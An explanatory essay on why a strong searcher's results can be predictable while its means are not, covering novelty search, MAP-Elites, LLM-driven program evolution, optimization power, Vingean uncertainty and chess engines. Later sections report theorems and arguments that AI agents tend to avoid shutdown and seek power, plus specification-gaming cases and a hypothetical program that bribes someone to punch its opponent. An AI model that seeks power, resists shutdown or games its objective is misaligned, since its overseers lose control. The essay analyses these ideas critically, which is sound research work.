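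*Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013), by Armita Nourmohammad and colleagues, shows that this combination of predictable traits and unpredictable genotypes is a general feature of traits that depend on many sites, and grows stronger as the number of sites increases. A related paper, *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013), measures predictability by comparing the entropy of a trait within one population with its entropy across all populations pooled. If a single population covers most of the pooled range, a biologist can learn a lot about the others by measuring it. The trait's predictability is small without selection, but selection for a particular trait value can bring it close to its maximum, while the genotypes remain unpredictable.

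This is a stronger version of the difference between choices and outcomes in tic-tac-toe, and it also explains why someone may be able to predict the result of a search without predicting the means. It makes Conway Morris and Gould each partly right, at least for traits under steady selection. However, it doesn't show that selection would favour the same traits if life were replayed, because the surroundings, including the other species, would also be different.

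### Where a planning agent differs

Ochs and Desai metaphorically describe large populations as more "farsighted". In the example, a population needs about 12 million organisms for an even chance of finding a combination two steps away, and thousands of them must live with a harmful mutation along the way. A chess player, however, can consider a temporary loss in their head and reject it without making the move. A planner may therefore escape local peaks that would trap a population for thousands of generations.

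A larger population both produces more candidates and makes selection among them stricter, but in an agent these two things can vary separately. A larger population also doesn't always reach higher fitness in a given time. So we can't use Szendro's curve to predict how the variety of solutions changes with an agent's capability.

Finally, a population has to start from the genotypes it already has, whereas an engineer who can't improve a bridge design any further can abandon it and try a different kind. Programmers who search using simulated evolution can also change the rules, for instance by rewarding candidates for being new.

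## Search methods that reward novelty, from 2008 to language-model evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It scores a population of candidate solutions with a fitness function, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The programmer sets the strength of selection, so the effect of strong selection on variety is easy to see.

Many of these programs use tournament selection, which chooses each parent by drawing a few candidates at random and keeping the best. Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 is better than all the others, and there is no mutation. When its copies make up a share x of the population, a tournament of k candidates includes none of them with probability (1 − x)^k, so their expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − x)^k.

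| Generation | Share of the best type, tournaments of 2 | Share of the best type, tournaments of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 72% |
| 4 | 15% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 92% | 100% |

With tournaments of five, 99 of the 100 original candidates have no descendants after about four generations. After that, only mutation adds variety, and small mutations can't move the population off the peak it has reached.

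When the set of options is fixed, those tied for best are chosen equally often, but in an evolving population one of them tends to take over. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022), in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, built a problem with 100 equally good solutions. Each candidate is a list of 100 numbers, and only its largest number counts. They evolved 512 candidates for 50,000 generations, and with tournaments of eight, all 50 runs ended with the whole population on a single solution. Which solution that is depends on chance and varies between runs.

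This loss of variety can also lower the final score. In another of their problems, 100 paths look the same at first but lead to peaks of different heights. Tournament selection scored highly only in the few runs that happened to start up a good path. Lexicase selection, which preserves specialists by comparing candidates on one number at a time in a random order, consistently scored highly.

Variety also matters when a program combines two parents to make a child. Foxabbott's *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)* describes a puzzle in which a string of n bits scores higher the more 1s it has, except that strings just short of all 1s score badly. At the edge of this gap, each string in the population still has k wrong bits. Mutation alone must flip all k at once, which takes on the order of n^k tries. But two parents with wrong bits in different places can have a child that takes the right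 bits from each, and a population that stays varied needs only about n log n tries. For 100 bits and a gap of 4, ignoring constant factors, that is a few hundred tries instead of 100 million.

### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

An objective is deceptive if following improvements in the score leads a search away from the best solution. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap. To get free, you have to push them together first. In the terms of the previous section, the best solution lies across a fitness valley.

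Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed to stop rewarding the objective altogether. They tested the idea further in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Their algorithm, novelty search, works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour is the place where it ends up.
2. Compute the candidate's novelty, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15.
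3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed from the most novel candidates.
5. Stop when a candidate happens to solve the task.

The objective appears only in the last step. The archive keeps the search from returning to places it has already been.

They tested this on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and the harder one forced a robot to move far from the goal before reaching it. They compared novelty search with the same algorithm rewarding closeness to the goal, and with random selection. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

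| What the algorithm rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding nothing. Robots selected for closeness clustered in the dead ends, while novelty search spread its robots across the whole maze.

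Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their problem with 100 equally good solutions. By the end of the runs, novelty search had candidates heading towards more of the solutions than any other method did, but it hadn't fully reached any of them.

### Does novelty fail in large spaces?

One objection to novelty search is that there are too many ways to be new. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that it does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could wander off into empty space, where each new stopping place counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100.

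They replied that a large space need not be a problem in itself. In another test they restored the walls and recorded each robot's position 200 times along its route, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They suggested this is because their algorithm starts with very simple networks and adds connections gradually, so it tries simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

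The results of the two tests are compatible. Inside the walls, a robot soon has to learn to steer to end up anywhere new, while outside them it can keep reaching new places by driving off at slightly different angles. The outcome depends on whether a robot can count as new without learning anything useful, and that depends on how the programmer describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the algorithm treated robots in opposite corners as the same if they were equally far from it, and it solved the enclosed maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

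### MAP-Elites and stepping stones

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced, rewards both variety and quality. The programmer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm then looks for the best solution in every cell:

1. Generate some random candidates, measure their features and scores, and put each in its cell. If two fall in the same cell, keep the better one.
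2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's features and score, and find the cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In quality-diversity algorithms, a heavy, slow robot never competes with a light, fast one, so the strongest type can't take over.

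Mouret and Clune tried MAP-Elites on simulated soft robots made of blocks of muscle, soft tissue and bone. They scored each robot by how far it travelled in ten seconds, and used a grid with 128 levels of bone content and 128 of body size. In earlier work with the same simulator, most designs within a run had looked alike, and the variety came from comparing separate runs. MAP-Elites produced a wide range of designs in a single run, from flexible two-legged robots resembling rabbits to slow ones with heavy shells. The designs differed between runs, but the maps showed much the same relationship between body type and speed.

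The stepping stones appeared in a second task, in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four of the final networks and found that each lineage had passed through distant parts of the grid. Networks that were the best of their own unusual type had become ancestors of good networks of quite different types. An algorithm that kept only the top scorers would probably have discarded many of these ancestors. This may explain why MAP-Elites also found a better single network than a traditional algorithm that searched only for the best one.

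With the soft robots, however, the best design from MAP-Elites was not significantly faster than the traditional algorithm's. On average, its designs also fell further short of the best known design for each cell, probably because it had to spread the same number of tests over many more cells. Mouret and Clune called all of these data preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

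Solutions that behave differently may still have similar genotypes. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that the best solutions in all the cells are likely to lie in one small part of the space of genotypes. This is the reverse of the body-size example, where a vast number of genotypes produced the same trait. Whether the robots appear to converge may therefore depend on whether we compare their genotypes or their movements.

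### How weak searchers surprise people

Evolutionary algorithms often find solutions that their programmers had not considered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of this from researchers and sorts them into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, software bugs that evolution exploited, solutions better than the researchers had thought possible, and solutions that closely resemble ones in nature.

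In one story, researchers used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a six-legged robot to walk with its feet on the ground for different fractions of the time. They assumed that walking without the feet ever touching the ground was impossible, but the algorithm found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. In another, programs competed at a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one evolved program won by playing moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

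In a similar case, Mouret and Clune's soft robots were unusually fast when they were one block thick, because of some quirk in the simulator. Mouret and Clune noticed this because these robots formed a thin strip of high scores on the map. They estimate that traditional algorithms might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to find the strip.

These algorithms made random changes and kept those that scored well, without understanding robots or games. A search method can therefore surprise an expert without being generally more capable, just by testing options the expert would never consider. People leave out walking upside down because it seems absurd, but random mutation can still produce it.

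The collection can't show how common such surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues chose its stories from 90 that researchers had volunteered. They describe it as a "greatest hits" collection. Surprise also depends on what the observer expected. The fourth group of stories is about surprising convergence, where evolution in a computer arrived at the same solution as evolution in nature.

### Language models as the source of variation

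Most random changes to a computer program break it. Because a language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, it can propose changes that are likely to leave the program runnable and may improve it. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaced random mutation with a language model. It repeatedly showed the model some of the better programs found so far, asked for a new one, and ran that program to score it.

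To preserve variety, FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs. It regularly wiped out the worst half of the populations and restarted each with a good program from a surviving one. FunSearch also made progress on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, one of its programs built a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

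AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models and edits whole programs rather than a single function. Its store of past programs combines separate populations with a scheme based on MAP-Elites. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A matching score doesn't mean that AlphaEvolve found the same construction as earlier mathematicians. When Google DeepMind gave the model the original program every time instead of its own earlier discoveries, the results were worse, which suggests that stepping stones matter here too.

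Some later systems filter for novelty directly. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, rejects a proposed program if it is too similar to programs it already has. Sakana AI reported that this made the search more efficient.

### Which language models search well

Language models bring expectations about what a good solution looks like, so searches that use them may need a different balance between novelty and refinement. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models in the same evolutionary loop. The eight tasks were finding short tours of 30 and 60 cities, writing instructions for summarizing and for simplifying text, finding equations for two physical datasets, and writing rules for packing two sets of items into bins.

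Every model started from the same population on a given task and ran twice for 30 generations, producing about 72,000 candidates in all. The loop chose parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring higher scores, and kept only the best candidates for the next generation. Zhang and colleagues measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. They also recorded each run's breakthrough rate, the fraction of generations in which its best score improved.

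| Predictor | Share of the variation in final scores it explains |
|---|---|
| Average novelty | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | 0.2% |
| Model's score without evolution | 10% |
| Breakthrough rate | 20% |
| Score without evolution and breakthrough rate together | 25% |

Novelty barely predicted a run's final score. A model's ability to solve the task unaided was a better predictor, but models with similar ability could end with very different scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 53 unaided and 77 after evolution, while the much smaller Mistral 24B rose from 43 to 82, the highest final average.

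The successful runs made frequent small gains. The result for breakthrough rate is partly circular, since a run that keeps beating its own best score will tend to finish with a high one. Better evidence comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues paired models with similar unaided scores, one of which more often produced candidates that improved on their parents, and had the other model produce a growing share of the candidates. Final scores fell sharply on the 60-city tours and the bin packing, and less consistently on the summarizing instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the paired models may also differ in other ways.

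Strong models also tended to localize their search. On the 60-city tours, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one region of similar solutions, while Mistral 7B kept drifting between distant regions and made little progress. Across all the runs, though, the spread of a generation's candidates did not by itself predict breakthroughs. It changed the effect of novelty. With everything in standard deviations, one extra unit of novelty went with a change in the breakthrough rate of

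0.070 − 0.090 × spread

where average spread is zero. That is a gain of 0.16 when the candidates are one unit more tightly clustered than average, and a loss of 0.02 when they are one unit more scattered. New ideas helped when they were variations on something that already worked. These effects are small, and the benefit of novelty on its own had disappeared by the next generation.

The result doesn't contradict the maze experiments, because Zhang's loop gave unusual candidates little chance to lead to better ones. Novelty search and MAP-Elites keep unusual candidates even if they score badly, but this loop soon discarded them. Its runs were also short, producing at most about 300 new candidates each, whereas novelty search needed an average of 35,000 robots to solve the hard maze. Zhang and colleagues varied the randomness of two models' outputs but not the selection rule.

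The study's models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Larger changes were associated with lower final scores in the study only because they less often improved on their parent solutions. A more capable model might make large changes that still improve on their parents.

Zhang and colleagues measured how spread out the candidates were within a run, not whether different models ended up with the same solution. Two good refiners could each settle into a small region and still finish with quite different tours of the same 60 cities.

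## Predicting the results of a smarter agent but not its actions

A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing what moves the grandmaster will make. Since 2008, several writers on AI have built a theory of smarter agents on observations like this. The theory is about what an observer can predict, not how much an agent's solutions vary. A program that makes the same move every time is still unpredictable to someone who can't work out what that move is.

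### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. An observer lists every possible outcome, ranks them by the optimizer's preferences, and finds what share are at least as good as the one it reached. The optimization power in bits is

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

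A result in the top one-millionth counts as about 20 bits, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The best of a million random tries would be roughly that good.

An outcome that is unlikely to happen by chance can still be reachable in many ways. For example, one safe might have a million possible codes, one of which opens it, while another has a trillion, a million of which open it. A random code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening either safe, so opening either takes about 20 bits of optimization. But ten burglars who open the first safe must all enter the same code, while ten who open the second could each enter a different one.

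The number of bits also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", opening either safe is worth just 1 bit. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader described an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then searches the universe to make sure.

Another reader, Toby, compared two tasks that both involve writing 10 million bits. In the first, all neighbouring bits must match. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Success counts as fewer bits because far more strings qualify, yet the song seems much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately think of a short program that solves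 it. It would be harder than the second for someone trying random strings.

Other readers objected that the measure ignores how many tries an optimizer needed, so it doesn't measure capability, which depends on the available resources. It is more reliable for comparing two optimizers with the same preferences and possible outcomes, because the one that reached the better outcome never gets fewer bits, however an observer weights the outcomes.

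Yudkowsky also explained that it is useful to think of a system as an optimizer when we can't predict its steps in detail but can predict that it will end up in a narrow set of outcomes. But if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that it "wants" to.

### Why a surprising move can be a good one

Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being confident of the result. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he couldn't write convincingly about minds much greater than his own.

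The main example in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew how it chose between moves and that it would steer towards winning positions.

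Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but very different ones about who will win.

An unexpected move also means something different depending on which program plays it. For simplicity, suppose that in either case a strong player takes over after the move. An ordinary move would give the program a 60% chance of winning. A strange move would give away its queen, and you think it's 90% likely to be a blunder that leaves a 20% chance of winning, and 10% likely to be a brilliant move that gives a 90% chance. Deep Blue can tell which it is, so you expect it to play the strange move 10% of the time.

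| Program | Chance of winning before the move | Chance of winning after the strange move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 63% | 90% |
| RandomBlue | 57% | 27% |

Deep Blue plays the strange move only if it is brilliant, while RandomBlue plays it one time in ten regardless.

Arbital says that an unexpected move from Deep Blue is generally bad news for its opponent, but there are exceptions. Suppose you know that a strange move gives Deep Blue a 40% chance of winning. The ordinary move gives it a 60% chance, unless the move has a hidden flaw that lowers this to 20%, and you think a flaw is 10% likely. Deep Blue will play the strange move only if the flaw is real, so seeing that move lowers your estimate of its chances from 58% to 40%. The rule works when you were less sure about the surprising move than about the one you expected, as people often are with sacrifices.

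None of this implies that strong players choose varied moves. De Groot's grandmasters largely agreed on the winning move that the experts missed. An expert who could have predicted their choice would have had good reason to play it. We would need to measure how often the strongest chess engines choose the same move.

### Rich domains and unimagined options

A smarter agent can surprise us only if it has room to do better than we can. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits its claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a related idea, the rich domain, where adding computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far.

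Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people can learn to play it perfectly and no program can then beat them. A problem can also be too hard to be rich. If one solution is excellent and all the others are equally bad, a search has nothing to guide it, and a smarter agent may do no better than we do.

Even in tic-tac-toe, someone who knows perfect play can't say which opening a perfect player will choose, and being smarter wouldn't help them predict it, because all the openings tie for best.

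An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't imagine or search through all the options it might use. It is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts that we don't, so that we might not recognize its solution even if we saw it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the house's surfaces, but they wouldn't see why a sketch of an air conditioner was a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

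A less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches options that people don't consider. One example is the simulated robot that walked upside down on its elbows. A domain can also be larger than it appears, because a game-playing program's options can include actions anywhere in the world. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

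### What Yampolskiy's proof shows

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

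At most, this proves that nobody can predict every decision exactly. Someone who predicts each of a chess program's moves with 95% accuracy will get all 40 moves of a game right only about 13% of the time. On average they will get two moves wrong, which may be enough to lose. The proof doesn't rule out predictions this good, and Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction is possible.

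He also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the observer. The proof doesn't support this, and there are simple exceptions. When there is a checkmate in one move, a grandmaster is easier to predict than a beginner, because the grandmaster will almost always play it and the beginner may overlook it.

The second step also has a loophole. A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's Principle pointed out that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. This would take far too long to be useful in a game, but it means the argument applies only to people with limited time and no machine to help them.

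Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow either. If a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, we can be certain that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will choose. Proving that an AI acting in the real world will stay within safe limits is much harder, but unpredictable actions alone don't make such a proof impossible.

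### Different goals, similar steps

We can predict that Deep Blue will win only if we know it is trying to. Instrumental convergence is the claim that we can predict some of an agent's intermediate steps without knowing its final goal, because the same steps help with many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources among these steps. Yampolskiy accepts this claim too, and expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same instrumental goals.

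Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and acts to collect as much reward as possible. To see what "most" goals favour, they take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so going right is best in the other four.

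The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose action A leaves more futures available than action B, including a relabelled copy of B's futures. Whenever B is better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes A better. Under certain conditions, A is therefore optimal for at least as many shufflings of the rewards as B is.

Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the average ability to achieve goals from there:

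POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward an agent can collect starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E averages over possible sets of rewards. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

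For agents that maximize their long-run average reward, the theorems imply that most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown if there are several other states where the agent could stay. But these results describe where agents end up, not how they get there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most sets of rewards. They also note that counting every shuffling equally may not reflect which rewards are likely in practice.

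Agents can converge on a first step and still vary greatly later. Suppose Pac-Man could reach 99 different endings by going right and only death by going left, with all 100 endings worth different amounts. Going right would be best for 99% of the ways to shuffle those values among the endings. Across agents with these different goals, the effective number of first moves would be about 1.06, while the effective number of endings would be 100. Deep Blue is the reverse case, since we can predict the ending but not the moves.

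### Agents that do not maximize

Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that don't find the best option. If one set of outcomes contains n separate copies of another, then at least n times as many shufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is true of agents that choose the best of k random options, follow the exp(βU) rule, or use a threshold, and even of agents that always choose the worst outcome.

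In the example with three endings, each of these agents survives two thirds of the time on average over the six orders, and so does an agent that picks an ending at random. The agents therefore tend to survive because they survive in two of the three endings, not because they choose well among them.

Capability matters because it affects which endings an agent can reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing its rewards couldn't make it leave. Most of the game's possible final screens lie outside that room, so an algorithm that explores well enough to reach them should leave under most sets of rewards. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better algorithms will make more similar instrumental choices.

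If they are right, having more reachable options makes agents with different goals act more alike early on. However, their argument about learning algorithms is partly informal, and it relies on counting possible outcomes rather than training agents with many different rewards.

### How much convergence to expect

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

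Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. The agent can care about its actions themselves as well as their results. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With n actions, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four. So with three actions, someone who knows only that the desires are random can be at most 50% confident of any one choice.

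He does find three tendencies:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An action with many possible results has an average value, which is rarely extreme. An action with one certain result is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for 100 days. It should take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all 99 others, so it will usually wait.
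- **Preserving its own desires.** In many simple decisions, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose what it now prefers, while an agent that changes them may choose something else.

The second tendency agrees with Turner's theorems, but it isn't the same as a tendency to survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice each time it survives. Gallow shows that the agent will probably play at least once, because playing leads to more choices. He also stresses that an action can become more likely without becoming likely. In one of his examples, the chances of choosing three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

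In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the counting behind Turner's theorems. In Thorstad's example, designers replace an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most sets of rewards favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless.

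The natural reply is that an agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown loses its support. As with the safes, the answer depends on what we count as different. We could count only the differences agents are likely to care about, but then we would have to know something about their goals, and the theorems were meant to hold without that knowledge.

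*Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* gives more support to the idea of convergence. It argues formally that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but also proves that no such goal can rank every option an agent might face. It argues that convergence will predict behaviour better if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

These positions are mostly predictions about different parts of behaviour. The main disagreement is over how strongly agents with unknown goals will favour the same steps.

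| Position | What the observer knows | What is predictable | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean uncertainty | The agent's goal and that it is very capable | The result | The exact actions |
| Yampolskiy | The agent's goal | Statistical patterns and instrumental goals | The complete sequence of exact actions |
| Turner and colleagues | The available options, but not the goal | A tendency to keep options open | The final outcome the agent prefers |
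| Gallow | The decision, but not the desires | Three tendencies, which may be weak | Whether the agent will take a particular action |

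## Whether the strongest chess engines play alike, from AlphaZero to 2026

Strong chess engines usually draw with each other when they start from an even position, but they may reach those draws through different moves.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Elo ratings predict how much one player will score against another, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of

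1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game. That is 50% for equal players, 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

Testers usually start engine games from prepared openings. Stefan Pohl, who compiles such openings, had Stockfish 16 play another leading engine, Torch 1, from many sets of them. The table shows three of the results from Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, each based on 1,000 games.

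| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's Elo lead | Effective number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6.4% | 91.6% | 2.0% | 15 | 1.4 |
| Unbalanced | 37.5% | 47.0% | 15.5% | 78 | 2.8 |
| More unbalanced | 43.0% | 32.9% | 24.1% | 67 | 2.9 |

The engines were the same throughout, so the draw rate depends heavily on where games start. From a balanced opening, usually neither engine makes a mistake big enough to lose. An unbalanced opening gives White a clear advantage that may or may not be enough to win, so smaller differences in skill can decide the game. Each engine plays both sides of every opening to keep the match fair.

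Openings that give White too large an advantage are also uninformative, because each engine then wins with White. Pohl therefore recommends openings that produce draws in about 45% to 60% of games. Stockfish's developers began testing new versions on unbalanced openings in August 2021. Pohl expected this to cut the draw rate in their tests from about 90% to 50% (*New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, 2021).

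The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest between engines, does the same. Its 2025 final was between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), Jeroen Noomen wanted to avoid a huge number of uninteresting draws, so he chose 50 openings that mostly left one side ahead by about 1.00 on the engines' scale, on the edge between a draw and a win.

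Noomen also had both engines analyse each candidate opening for 7 to 10 minutes, and preferred those where they predicted different continuations. He may have done this because the engines play each opening twice, switching colours. If both would always choose the same moves, the second game would repeat the first and neither engine would come out ahead.

Strong engines can play the same moves for long stretches. My TCEC Experience, a blog, compared the paired games from the 2024 final between Stockfish and Leela. In 88% of pairs, both engines made the same first choice after the prepared opening, but 54% of the pairs had diverged within one move. In the pair that matched the longest, the games were the same for 25 turns, and White won both.

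Draws in TCEC finals have become much rarer. Chessdom lists 81 draws in 100 games in the 2018–19 final, 43 in 2025 and 36 in early 2026, when Stockfish beat a new challenger, Reckless, by 41 wins to 23. Much of this fall is probably due to the choice of openings, so it isn't evidence that engines now play less alike.

Engines can keep improving even when their games from balanced openings end in draws. Next Chess Move, a site that tests Stockfish, found that a version from November 2025 was 118 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 15, from 2022, in one batch of 486 games from unbalanced openings. The newer version won one game and drew the other in 162 of the 243 pairs, but it won both games in only one pair.

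### How often engines choose the same move

A more direct test is to show two engines the same positions and count how often they choose the same move. In 2019, Kai Laskos did this with about 8,300 quiet positions from real games and posted the results in a forum thread, *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?* Laskos first compared Leela networks from separate training runs, giving them a tenth of a second per position.

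| Leela networks | Same move |
|---|---|
| One early network and late networks from several runs | 48–50% |
| Late networks from different runs | 71–75% |
| Two late networks from the same run | 82% |

The early network came from the same run as one of the late networks, but the two agreed only 48% of the time. That late network agreed far more often with late networks from other runs. Agreement therefore depended more on how long the networks had trained than on which run they came from.

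Laskos then gave Stockfish more time and more processor cores, and gave the Leela networks 0.3 seconds. The table shows how often Stockfish agreed with five other engines, whose thinking times stayed the same.

| Compared with | Stockfish, 0.1 s on one core | Stockfish, 0.5 s on four cores | Stockfish, 3 s on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Leela network | 49.7% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| Early Leela network | 43.1% | 43.6% | 43.3% |
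| Stockfish 10 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Komodo 12.3 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 47.1% |
| Fruit 2.1, a much weaker engine | 37.5% | 37.2% | 34.8% |

With this many positions, chance alone would typically move each figure by only about half a point. When searching longer changed Stockfish's choice, the late Leela network more often chose the new move than the old one, while Komodo and Fruit more often chose the old one. Shared design can't easily explain this, because Stockfish and Leela search differently and Stockfish's choices did not move closer to the early Leela network's. The simplest explanation is that both engines were getting better at finding the same good moves, though they still chose different moves in 44% of the positions.

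### How often perfect players would agree

The positions were meant to offer several good moves, but many didn't. Ferdy, another participant in the thread, had Stockfish analyse each one for one second. In about 40% of them, it rated its first choice at least a quarter of a pawn above its second.

Laskos used a hypothetical example to show how much agreement to expect. Suppose 60% of positions have one best move, 40% have two equally good ones, and perfect players choose between equals at random. Two perfect players then agree

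0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 80%

of the time. Now suppose a weaker player finds the best move in 70% of the first kind of position, and one of the two best moves in 80% of the second kind. It agrees with a perfect player

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 × ½ = 58%

of the time. If two such weaker players err independently and never choose the same wrong move, they agree

0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.8² × ½ = 42%

of the time. Agreement therefore rises with skill in this example, but stops well short of 100%.

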